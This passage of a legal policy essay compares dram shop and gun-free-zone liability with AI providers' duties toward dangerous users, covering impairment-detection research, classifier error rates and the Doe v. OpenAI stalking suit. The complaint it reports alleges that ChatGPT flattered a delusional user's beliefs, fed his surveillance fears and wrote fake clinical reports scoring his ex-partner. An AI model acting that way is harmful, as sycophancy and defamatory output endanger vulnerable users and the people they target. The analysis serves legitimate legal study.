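The scope of Wisconsin's immunity is less clear. Suppose a bartender keeps serving an armed man who is shouting threats, and the man shoots another customer. The victim would say the claim is about serving the man alcohol and failing to call the police, not about the decision to allow guns. That seems right, though the bar would certainly argue otherwise, and Wisconsin's alcohol laws might defeat the part of the claim about serving him. The Texas safe harbour for bars at least requires employers to send their staff on a course, whereas Wisconsin owners get immunity by not posting a sign that bans guns.

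### Do the bans reduce shootings?

There is little rigorous evidence on whether gun-free zones affect violent crime. RAND, an American research organisation, spent a decade grading studies of gun laws. In RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), no study of gun-free zones met its standard. By early 2023 RAND rated the evidence on violent crime "inconclusive", according to Civil Beat (2023), a Hawaii news site, which reported the rating while the state was drawing up its own bans. The last edition of the review draws on 207 studies of 18 kinds of policy, but RAND (2026) still found many areas without rigorous research. An inconclusive rating does not show that bans fail. RAND's *The Gun Laws That Work, and the Gun Laws That Don't* (2022) notes that studies finding no significant effect were usually too weak to detect one.

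In *State Laws Restricting Concealed Handguns in Sensitive Places*, Rencken, Ruben and colleagues (2026) surveyed the states' rules as of 2024 because they knew of no other current and comprehensive count.

Most of the direct evidence comes from Reeping's team, whose study of Texas bars is the most relevant here. The team compared places on either side of the 51 percent line, adjusting for whether each was a bar or a restaurant, how much alcohol it sold, the local population and how many other bars were nearby. They found 37 percent fewer shootings in and within 50 metres of gun-free places. Businesses that rely on alcohol sales probably attract more fights than restaurants, which would make the bans look less effective than they are. But these businesses may also be more likely to hire bouncers, who would prevent some shootings whether or not the law banned guns. A study that followed the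 same bars as they crossed the 51 percent line would be more convincing.

Reeping and colleagues also compared places that had an active shooting with similar businesses in the same county and year that did not. Active shootings were 62.5 percent less likely at gun-free establishments. This is not enough to support Reeping's claim of a "preventive effect" in UC Davis Health's *Study suggests gun-free zones do not attract mass shootings* (2024), because owners who ban guns may also lock side doors or employ guards. Reeping acknowledged to PsyPost, in *First-of-its-kind study shows gun-free zones reduce likelihood of mass shootings*, that the sample was small and that enforcement varied widely. The study is better evidence against the popular claim that killers seek out gun-free places, because if they did, such places should have been over-represented among the attacks.

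The team's other two studies found little evidence that bans reduce crime. In St. Louis, gun crime was about as common just inside the 1,000-foot zones around schools as just outside them, although it was 13.7 percent lower near schools when the zones were measured another way. When Arkansas, Georgia and Texas let people carry guns at 106 public universities, rates of major violence and burglary did not change significantly compared with 21 states that kept their bans.

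According to Reeping, a sign alone might work because most shootings are impulsive. A man who loses his temper and has to go home for his gun may calm down on the way. If so, bans should help most where people are quick to anger and have poor judgement, which is more likely in a bar at closing time than in a university library. The Texas and campus results fit that pattern, but two studies with such different methods cannot establish it.

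## How well impairment can be seen, at a bar and in a chat

Unlike a ban on guns in bars, the rule against serving drunk people requires staff to judge their customers. Most dram shop laws assume that a reasonable server will notice when a customer is drunk, and that the server will then stop serving him. Researchers have tested both assumptions and found that neither is very reliable. An AI provider never meets its users and has to judge them from what they type.

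### Actors who pretend to be drunk

Researchers usually test whether bar staff will serve drunk customers by sending in a sober actor who pretends to be drunk. Toomey, Wagenaar and colleagues (1999), in *Alcohol Sales to Pseudo-Intoxicated Bar Patrons*, sent three men to 24 bars in a Minnesota metropolitan area. Each man rumpled his hair, sprayed himself with whiskey, staggered to the bar, slurred a few confused questions and ordered a double vodka. If he was served, he left the drink and came back to order another. Over 63 visits, staff served 68% of first orders and 53% of second orders.

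The servers mentioned the actor's condition in only 5 of the 66 sales. One of them said, "I'll just give you one." Some never looked up. But other customers noticed at nearly every bar, so the signs were plain enough. Researchers elsewhere have interviewed staff afterwards. *What proportion of on-trade alcohol is served* (Holmes, Angus and colleagues, 2021) reports that these staff consistently said they had noticed but served the customer anyway, because they were busy, wanted to avoid a row or did not want to spoil the mood. A few sold the actor more than he had asked for.

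Later results are mostly worse. Staff at 73 randomly chosen venues in one British city served the actors on 84% of attempts, according to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Law preventing illegal sales of alcohol to drunken customers 'routinely broken'* (2014). Karen Hughes, one of the researchers, said in *Alcohol Still Sold to Obviously Drunk Patrons* that many servers had clearly identified the actors as drunk. Newswire's *Restaurants, Bars Still Serving Alcohol to Intoxicated Patrons* reports that only 21% of 300 bars and restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area refused service, and that they refused 31% of the women but 8% of the men. When researchers tested about 400 places in Minnesota during the pandemic, 98% served the actor, according to Newswise's *Restaurants and bars overserve alcohol despite policy designed to deter them*.

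Minnesota lets victims sue bars and requires bars to insure against such claims, yet its bars served nearly everyone. California's law, which gives bars almost complete immunity, therefore may not explain the results there. The evidence suggests that dram shop liability has reduced road deaths, but probably not mainly by making bartenders refuse service.

### Real drinkers are harder to judge

The actors in these studies were meant to look unmistakably drunk. Real drinkers often don't, according to *Recognising intoxication in healthcare* (Smith, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a review of fifty years of research. In a 1983 experiment, Langenbucher and Nathan asked 76 police officers, bar staff and students to judge people with blood alcohol levels of zero, 0.05% or 0.10%. About a quarter of the judgements were right, and most of those concerned sober people. In 2001, Brick and Carpenter showed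 police officers videos of drinkers. Even among drinkers at about 0.15%, nearly twice the usual American driving limit, the officers recognised only 56% as intoxicated.

Observers also mistake sober people for drunk ones. Gentilello and colleagues compared emergency staff's impressions of 462 injured patients with blood tests. The staff missed 23% of the intoxicated patients and wrongly judged 26% of the sober ones to be intoxicated. They misjudged sober patients more often when the patients were young, male or dishevelled, and experienced staff did no better than new ones. Intoxication is especially hard to see in heavy drinkers. In a study of people with alcohol use disorder, more than a fifth showed no signs of it with blood alcohol above 0.2%.

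Police judge impairment better with structured tests, such as walking heel to toe or standing on one leg, but bartenders don't give customers these tests.

Bars therefore serve drunk customers for two reasons. Servers usually choose to serve a customer who looks as drunk as the actors did, and they may serve one who looks less drunk because they cannot tell that he is impaired. Better training can help servers recognize impairment, but they also need a reason to refuse the customers they can see are drunk.

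### What training and inspections changed

Stockholm has the best results. In 1996, bar staff there refused 5% of the actors' orders. The city then began a two-day course for them, including three hours on handling conflict, and the licensing board increased its inspections from about 1,600 in 1997 to more than 4,000 in 2016. Elgán, Andréasson and Gripenberg (2024), in *Long-term effects of an alcohol prevention program at licensed premises*, report that refusals rose to 47% in 1999, 70% in 2001 and 77% in 2016, when actors visited 146 places.

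The programme probably caused much of that rise, but the study cannot prove it, because by 1999 refusals had risen equally in the two halves of the city that the researchers had planned to compare. They attributed this to trained staff changing jobs, though citywide publicity might have had the same effect. Refusal rates also varied greatly by actor. In 2016, staff refused one actor 48% of the time and another 96%, although both had learned the same scene. An attempt to copy the programme in Oslo failed.

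American results suggest that enforcement does more than training. *Evaluation of Responsible Beverage Service to Reduce Impaired Driving* (Fell, Fisher and colleagues, 2017) reports that refusals rose from 18% to 54% of visits when one Michigan county stepped up enforcement. After the paper's own trial, which combined training with three enforcement visits, the bars in Monroe County, New York, still refused none of the actors, although their real customers' average blood alcohol eventually fell compared with that of customers at similar bars. Elgán and colleagues note that training alone has had little effect on whom bars serve. Training, which the Texas safe harbour rewards, is therefore the part of the Stockholm programme least likely to work by itself.

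### What a provider can see

An AI provider cannot smell alcohol on a user, but it has evidence that a bartender lacks. Its users describe their plans, fears and grievances in writing, often for months, so it can compare a user's latest messages with earlier ones. It also has a record of what an agent did for the user, such as looking up an address. Software can scan these records and flag worrying passages for human reviewers, and people outside the company can report a user who is threatening them.

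In March 2026, a 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described where she spent her time and planned to wait for her in a gym car park. According to Park Ji-eun (2026) in the Korean news site iNews24, OpenAI's system detected the danger, the company reviewed the messages and reported him to the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had also told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns.

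OpenAI had no way to check. A provider does not see the user's face or the bottle on his desk. It may not know whether the account holder or his flatmate is typing, or what the user has told a competitor's chatbot. Someone who describes a murder plan may be a novelist, or a would-be murderer pretending to be one.

People cannot read every chat, and human review has so far been a bottleneck. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages among the millions it has to search. Alerts can fail too. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a test of the warnings that OpenAI promises to parents.

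A chat can give the injured person better evidence than a bar does. Dram shop plaintiffs often have only a blood test from which to infer how drunk the customer seemed, whereas a chat leaves a transcript of exactly what the provider received, if the provider has kept it. The parties would then argue about whether anyone at the company noticed the impairment, or should have.

### How many users show signs

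OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimates. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Some users were in both groups.

By February 2026, more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the October rates still applied, about 630,000 of them would show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal planning. The update gave no new rates, and an April article in STAT, excerpted in Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026), still used the October ones.

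These estimates describe what conversations look like and are not diagnoses, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. They also do not count users who are dangerous to other people, which is the number that matters most for third-party liability.

OpenAI reported making more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. Nobody can tell whether 200 is a lot without knowing how many users the company flagged or reviewed, or how many referrals proved justified.

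### Error rates of delusion detectors

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) shows how hard delusions are to detect in text. Researchers had a language model read each chat message, along with the three before it, and decide whether it endorsed a delusion. They compared its labels with the majority view of three human raters. Of the user messages the model labelled delusional, the raters 67% of the time had done the same, and the model caught 80% of the messages the raters had identified. But the raters agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which limits how closely any software can match their judgments.

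*AI Psychosis* (2026) reports much better results for a classifier trained on Reddit posts, half of them from forums associated with delusions. When tested on posts held back from training, it caught 88% of the delusion-related posts, and 94% of its flags were right. However, posts counted as delusion-related if they came from one of those forums, and two people who labelled a sample by hand agreed with that label only 80% of the time.

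The bigger difficulty is that delusion-related posts made up a large share of the test, whereas affected users are very rare on ChatGPT. The published scores imply that the classifier wrongly flags between 2% and 6% of ordinary posts. If it had the same error rates across a million users, 0.07% of whom were affected, it would flag about 600 users correctly and between 20,000 and 56,000 wrongly, so between 1% and 3% of its flags would be correct.

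Drunkenness is probably harder to detect in text than delusion. Typing errors and messages at 3 a.m. are weak evidence, and autocorrect removes many of the errors. Slurred speech would be audible in voice chat. *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (2026) applies language models to spoken diaries, but it covers delusions rather than drunkenness.

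### Why an accurate test can be wrong most of the time

A hypothetical, far better test would correctly classify 99% of affected people and 99% of everyone else. The table compares its results for a million chat users, of whom 0.07% are affected, and for 1,000 drinkers in bars, of whom 20% are drunk.

| | Chat users | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Affected or drunk | 700 | 200 |
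| Flagged correctly | 693 | 198 |
| Flagged wrongly | 9,993 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 6% | about 96% |

The test is equally accurate in both places, but a larger share of its flags are wrong in the chat. The chat has so many unaffected users that even a 1% error rate produces thousands of false flags, far more than the 693 correct ones. OpenAI made the same point in a footnote to its estimates, comparing the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

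The 20% is an assumption, but it is reasonable for a bar. Holmes and colleagues analysed drinking diaries covering about 140,000 occasions in British pubs, bars and similar places. On 17.5% of these occasions, the drinker had more than 16 units of alcohol (about seven pints of ordinary beer) if a man, or more than 12 if a woman.

Bartenders are far less than 99% accurate. If they had the same error rates as Gentilello's emergency staff, they would flag 154 of the 200 drunk customers and 208 of the 800 sober ones, so only 43% of their flags would be right. Dram shop laws reduce this problem by requiring obvious signs of intoxication, and a sober customer who is wrongly refused another beer loses very little.

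### What this means for a rule about visible signs

If the law required providers to cut off any user who showed a sign of psychosis, providers using the imaginary 99% test would cut off about fourteen unaffected people for each affected one. Some of the unaffected people would lose tools they use for work, and a few might lose the only place where they talk about their troubles. Most of the affected users would never have hurt anybody, and even psychiatrists find violence hard to predict.

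One remedy is to require stronger signs, much as Texas does by requiring obvious intoxication. Suppose a stricter test catches half of the affected users and wrongly flags one unaffected user in 10,000. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 350, miss another 350, and wrongly flag 100, so 78% of its flags would be right. A rule limited to explicit threats against a named person, like those the Florida man made, might work this way, but it would miss anyone who kept his intentions vague.

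The other remedy is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that, under changes OpenAI announced in October 2026, ChatGPT is to be more cautious about sharing information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. That is a sensible use of a weak signal, because a user who is only writing a thriller gets a vaguer answer about explosives, which probably does him little harm. Closing his account or calling the police needs stronger evidence.

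### Repeated flags and a victim's report

A second flag can supply that evidence, but only if it is independent of the first. Suppose the 99% test checks the 10,686 flagged users again, and its new errors are independent of its old ones. It would flag 686 of the affected users a second time and only about 100 of the unaffected users. The share of correct flags would rise from 6% to 87%.

In practice, errors often repeat because their cause persists. The thriller writer will set off the test every evening until he finishes his book. If half of the wrongly flagged users were like him and the test flagged them every time, about 5,050 unaffected users would receive a second flag. Only 12% of the twice-flagged users would be affected, a share only slightly higher than after one flag.

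*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes a pending lawsuit alleging that Google's system flagged one man's account 38 times in five weeks before he killed himself, and that Google never restricted it. The flags could be one mistake repeated 38 times, but they are much stronger evidence that something was wrong if different things triggered them. According to the complaint, he had uploaded photographs of knives and a video of himself crying. Someone has to review the conversations to find out whether the flags had one cause or several, and the same is true of the flags in the stalking suit against OpenAI.

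A victim's report is more valuable because it comes from outside the chat. A woman who says that a user has turned up at her door knows something that no analysis of his messages could establish. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose such reports arrive for about one in ten of the correctly flagged users and one in 500 of the wrongly flagged ones. That gives 69 reports about correctly flagged users and 20 about wrongly flagged ones, so a flag combined with a report would be right 78% of the time. Some reports will be malicious, but a reviewer can ask the person complaining for a police report or a screenshot, which isn't possible with an automated flag.

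### The privacy cost of looking harder

When a provider monitors chats more closely, its staff read things that users may have told nobody else, whereas a bartender who watches a customer more closely learns little that the rest of the room could not see. One former member of OpenAI's review team told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that she used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living. With the 99% test, about 94% of the people whose conversations a reviewer opened would be unaffected.

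Thorough review would also be very expensive. Running the test on 900 million users once a week would produce 9.6 million flags a week. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 20,000 full-time reviewers.

Lior also warns about the scale of the monitoring. A therapist has a limited number of patients, but an AI company holds the private conversations of millions of people, and a broad duty to monitor them could give governments access to what the company finds. Lior would therefore limit the duty to conversations that automated systems have already flagged. Lior also argues that such a duty would be easier to impose on AI companies than on therapists, because the law protects the confidentiality of chats less strongly. The legal obstacles are indeed lower, but the user's loss of privacy is just as real. Monitoring may also reduce safety if people who fear being reported stop describing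 their violent thoughts to a system that might have calmed them or alerted someone.

### The incentive not to look

Bars have a reason not to look closely for drunkenness, because a bar that refused everyone who was likely to be drunk would lose a good part of its trade. Holmes and colleagues estimate that in 2017, people who had already passed the usual threshold for a binge consumed 43% of all the alcohol drunk in British pubs, bars and similar places, and that people who had already passed three times that threshold consumed 10%.

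A provider would lose much less than a bar would by refusing impaired users, because they are a tiny share of its users. Its reasons for not looking for them are the cost of monitoring and the legal risk of finding them. If a company is liable only for dangers it knew about, every flag could become evidence against it, so its easiest defence is to flag nothing. Justice Vigil raised the same worry about petrol stations, which might take down their cameras.

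Lior recognises this incentive but expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance, given the clear evidence that serious harm can occur. A court could do so by asking what the provider should have known as well as what it knew, as courts already do in negligent entrustment cases. The company with no flags would then have to explain why it had no system for producing them. But the test must allow for reasonable mistakes. A company that monitors its users will sometimes judge a warning reasonably and still be wrong. If juries treat every such warning as proof of carelessness, its competitors will learn not to monitor their own users.

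Regularly publishing data on flags would make deliberate ignorance easier to spot. OpenAI plans to issue a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The report would be most useful if it gave the number of flags, the share that staff reviewed and how often flags were wrong. A low number of referrals could mean either that few users are dangerous or that few people are looking for them.

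## Doe v. OpenAI: restoring a dangerous user's account

On 9 April 2026 a San Francisco woman, using the name Jane Doe, sued several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. Her lawsuit applies negligent entrustment to an AI account. She alleges that OpenAI closed her former boyfriend's ChatGPT account as dangerous, reopened it a day later, and left it open after she reported that he was using it to stalk her.

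Doe's complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), contains only allegations. Doe had no access to the man's chats when her lawyers wrote it, so they relied on the ChatGPT reports he had sent her, what he had told her about his conversations, and emails between him and OpenAI on which he had blind-copied her.

### What Doe alleges

The man, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, came to believe that he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea after months of heavy use of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Doe alleges that GPT-4o praised his breakthrough, told him that powerful people were watching him, and treated helicopters near his home as evidence of the surveillance. In July 2025, when she urged him to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity".

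He also used ChatGPT to produce dozens of reports about Doe that looked like clinical assessments. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. He sent the reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

On 28 August 2025 OpenAI told the user that it was closing his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, which its automated system had flagged. He appealed, and the company answered the same day that it had carefully reviewed the account and would consider no more appeals. The next day it apologised, said it had closed the account incorrectly and let him back in. Doe alleges that a human member of the safety team decided to restore the account after looking at it.

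She also alleges that the account contained chats titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation" at the time. Her evidence is a screenshot the man sent her almost four weeks later, on 25 September, and elsewhere in the complaint her lawyers cite the same titles as signs that he got worse after OpenAI restored his account. It is therefore unclear whether the reviewer could have seen those chats. The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds. The law professor Eugene Volokh guesses in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that it refers to the man's theory that mothers with sleep apnoea suffocate their foetuses.

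When OpenAI did not immediately restore his paid subscription, he wrote to its safety team to complain. He linked to a report with Doe's full name in the title, calling it "AI scientific research". The team told him to check that he was logged into the right account. In reply, he begged someone to phone him about "a matter of life or death" and said he was writing 215 scientific papers so fast that he had no time to read them.

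On 13 November Doe reported him to OpenAI. She gave his name and email address, described him as her "ex-boyfriend and stalker", explained how he was using the reports, and asked the company to ban him permanently. A support employee replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that OpenAI was reviewing it, but she heard nothing more.

The threats grew worse over the next two months. In a voicemail on 31 December, the man warned Doe that she might not walk away with her "legs intact". That day he also had ChatGPT convert a message into Base64, which encodes data as text, and sent it to Doe and her family. The decoded message said that she had disappeared and that he had no evidence she was alive. On 6 January he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" Police arrested him later that month, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies for bomb threats and assault with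 a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility.

### Negligent entrustment, element by element

Doe's first count is negligent entrustment, the rule under which Deborah Kitchen sued K-Mart for selling a rifle to a drunk customer. Doe's other five counts allege negligence, defective design, two kinds of failure to warn, and unfair competition.

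OpenAI plainly had the power to refuse service, since it did so on 28 August. Its decision to reopen the account the next day concerned one particular man, whereas Apple, in the FaceTime case, had no information about the driver who caused the crash. It would be a poor excuse for OpenAI to say that reopening the account only put him back where he had been two days earlier, because the same argument would excuse someone who takes a drunk friend's car keys and then hands them back.

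Entrustment traditionally covers the supply of movable objects, but OpenAI gave the man access to a service that runs on its own computers. Doe's lawyers call ChatGPT a product that the company supplied. Their argument would be stronger under the companion rule about permitting an activity under the supplier's control, because OpenAI could end each conversation as well as the account.

The weapons flag may not be the best evidence that OpenAI knew the man was dangerous, though it is the most dramatic. Nobody outside the company has explained what triggered it. The man wrote obsessively about suffocation, which an automated system might mistake for an interest in chemical weapons. If that happened, the reviewer was right to reject the flag, but he may still have missed other signs of danger. The flag is also a poor match for the harm Doe suffered, which was harassment. Readmitting someone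 flagged for weapons is careless mainly because he may hurt people with weapons.

Doe's own report fits much better because it identified the user, the victim and the method, and described the kind of harm that continued afterwards. Janet Delana gave a Missouri gun shop a similar warning about her daughter, but the shop could not have checked it nearly as easily as OpenAI, which could have opened the account and looked for the reports. A former partner's accusation may be malicious, but OpenAI already held the evidence that would confirm or refute this one. Doe therefore has a much better case about what OpenAI did after 13 November than about its decision in August.

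Doe's lawyers also stress that the man was breaking OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid harassment and the profiling of individuals. A similar argument about K-Mart's own policy led to a second trial for Kitchen. A California court may take a different view, but it would be safer for Doe to use the policies to show that OpenAI recognised this kind of misuse.

Entrustment developed to compensate people for physical injuries. Doe describes panic attacks, damage to her reputation and such despair that she twice considered suicide, but she does not allege that the man physically injured her. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, Volokh points out that courts allow negligence claims for purely emotional harm only in a narrow range of cases. This may be her hardest obstacle. California makes an exception when the defendant has assumed a duty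 to the plaintiff personally. Doe could argue that OpenAI did so by promising to review her report, but the promise was one email from a support address, which is a weak basis for such a duty.

**Causation.** Doe told OpenAI in November that the harassment had already lasted seven months, so it began long before August, and she cannot blame the reopened account for what came earlier. Some of the later harassment did not depend on ChatGPT either. The man needed only a phone to leave voicemails, and free websites convert text to Base64 in seconds. But Doe alleges that he could not have written the long, official-looking reports so quickly by himself. He could have switched to a competing chatbot, but it would not have had the months of conversation that ChatGPT could draw on. Doe also alleges that OpenAI's apology emboldened him by confirming his belief that he was right and everyone else was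 wrong.

### The restraining order

On 8 April 2026 the criminal court released the man and dismissed the charges because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to the mental health facility. Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI the same day. They then applied for an emergency court order in Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), asking that OpenAI block his access, stop him from opening new accounts, tell Doe if he tried to return, warn the police and any other potential victims, and hand over his chats. OpenAI had agreed to suspend him and to take some steps against new accounts, but had not agreed to the rest.

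On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. This appears to conflict with its reply to Doe's report nearly five months earlier, unless "the situation" means only the man's release.

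The order is weak evidence about who will win. A California judge deciding whether to issue a restraining order weighs the plaintiff's chance of success and the harm each side would suffer, and strength on one can make up for weakness on the other. Doe feared for her life, while OpenAI stood to lose one customer it had already suspended. When Kahn issued the order, no judge had ruled on any of the six counts and the court had set no trial date. At the 6 May hearing, the court was to decide only whether to replace the order with a longer injunction.

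The user lost the most from the order, but he is not a defendant, was not in court, and had no one representing him. OpenAI's lawyers raised his rights by citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. They argued that barring someone from ChatGPT for every purpose was similarly too broad. Volokh accepts that OpenAI may drop a customer whenever it likes, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. But a judge who orders the company to drop a customer is acting for the government. Volokh asks whether a court could likewise order Google to close a suspect's Gmail account.

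The objection is procedurally sound. *Packingham* concerned a permanent ban covering thousands of people and many websites, so three weeks without one chatbot may well be constitutional for a man whom a court recently found mentally incompetent. But he should have a chance to contest it. Judges routinely issue short emergency orders against alleged abusers in their absence, then hold a hearing where the accused can respond. Doe could seek such an order against the man himself, forbidding him to use any software to harass her. It would also cover chatbots that OpenAI does not run, but it would work only if he obeyed it.

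### The First Amendment

OpenAI can also raise a First Amendment defense to the damages claim, as it can in almost any suit over what ChatGPT tells a user. American courts have repeatedly rejected negligence claims over films, songs and games that allegedly led someone to violence. The Volokh Conspiracy collects many of these decisions, including two from California. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), minors sexually attacked a child, imitating a scene in a television film, and in *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a 19-year-old shot himself after listening to a song about suicide. The courts feared that broadcasters would censor anything that might lead to a lawsuit. Some judges have also thought that "reasonable care" is too vague a standard for deciding what people may publish.

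Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson have argued that the same principles should protect AI output, chiefly for the sake of users. Volokh finds the injunction Doe wants especially troubling. Among other things, it would forbid ChatGPT to produce psychological analyses of identifiable people, so a history student could no longer ask it whether Richard Nixon was paranoid.

The claim for damages is easier to defend than the injunction. NBC showed one film to millions of viewers and knew nothing about the attackers, whereas OpenAI's system wrote about a named private woman for a man she had reported as her stalker. California's highest court also rejected a First Amendment defence in *Weirum*, where a radio contest had sent teenagers racing across Los Angeles. It reasoned that using words to create a physical danger did not make the station less responsible for it. *Weirum* would help Doe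 more if the man had physically injured her.

The entrustment count also has the advantage of challenging OpenAI's decision to give the man access, so a jury would not have to decide what ChatGPT should have written. OpenAI will reply that most of the injury came from words, so the count in effect punishes speech. That argument has some force for the reports, but it would be much weaker if an AI agent had found the victim's address and booked a car.

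*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is one of the few cases in which a judge has ruled on these questions for chatbots. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after months of conversation with characters on Character.AI, a service that lets users chat with fictional personalities. Character Technologies asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her claims, arguing that its chatbots' output was protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

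*Garcia* is a useful but limited precedent for Doe. Conway left the question open for later evidence, and another judge might decide that users' interests provide the explanation she wanted. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review her decision. A California state court does not have to follow it.

The argument has since come up in other lawsuits. A widow suing over a mass shooting at Florida State University has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In April 2026, a judge let the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself pursue a federal suit alongside a related state case, but the judge was deciding only whether the state case would resolve the federal claims, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation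 et al*.

Defamation is the clearest way around the First Amendment, because a private person can recover for a careless and damaging falsehood without any physical injury. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google failed to end a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements made by its AI. Volokh suggests that Doe might have such a claim. ChatGPT accused her of lying and of "covert psychological abuse", and a false statement to a single reader can be defamatory. OpenAI might also be liable for the copies the man sent to others, if it should have foreseen that he would do so. However, her complaint contains no defamation count. Such a count would make OpenAI liable for what its own system wrote, regardless of who asked for it, and would not settle whether the company should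 have kept serving this man.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of information supplied by others. Plaintiffs in situations much like Doe's have lost because of it. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend put up fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr, and more than a thousand men turned up at his home and workplace expecting sex. Herrick complained to Grindr dozens of times. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred most of his claims because his former boyfriend had written the profiles.

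ChatGPT wrote the reports about Doe. Section 230 does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information at issue. At oral argument in another case in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI that generates new content would fall outside the law's protection for this reason. Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss *Garcia*.

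OpenAI could still argue that ChatGPT merely rearranged what the man had typed. His accusations shaped the reports, but Doe says the invented scoring systems and clinical language made them look credible. The argument would be stronger for the Base64 message, where ChatGPT only encoded his own words.

OpenAI could also argue that Section 230 protects its decision of 29 August to restore the account. In *Fields v. Twitter* (2016), a federal judge in San Francisco rejected a claim that Twitter had unlawfully supplied accounts to the Islamic State, reasoning that deciding who may have an account is part of publishing. But Twitter's accounts allowed people to post their own messages to the public, while a ChatGPT account mainly gives a user access to material that the company's software writes for him. If Section 230 does not protect that material, it is hard to see why it should protect the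 decision to supply it.

OpenAI's reply to Doe's report could also matter. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo employee promised that the company would remove them. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred her negligence claim but not a claim based on the promise. Doe's lawyers have not pleaded a broken promise. To succeed on such a claim, Doe would have to show that she relied on the promise, for example by waiting for OpenAI to act instead of going to the police.

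### Whether a chatbot is a product

Doe's counts for defective design and strict liability for failure to warn require a product, and whether OpenAI's service is one is disputed. A case about a book shows why. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas and information in a book are not a product, even though the paper and binding are. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them as tools, like a compass.

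In *Garcia*, Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions in the conversations. A missing age check would therefore count as a product defect, but a chatbot's opinion of a user's girlfriend would not. Doe's design claim involves both design and expression. She objects to instructions that kept GPT-4o engaged and agreeable, which are part of the design, but the resulting outputs that hurt her were expressions.

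Many other plaintiffs need an answer to the same question. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge brought together a group of suits against OpenAI. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) puts the number at twelve. The group's official name, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026), describes what the plaintiffs claim and does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

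Doe's entrustment and negligence counts could survive even if ChatGPT is not a product. In 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles dismissed product liability claims against social media companies but let a negligence claim continue. The product question is therefore less important than it seems for a victim who says that a company knowingly served a dangerous man. Strict liability would not help Doe much because, as The Volokh Conspiracy notes, it generally requires physical injury, as negligence does.

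### Knowingly serving wrongdoers: *Taamneh* and *Cox*

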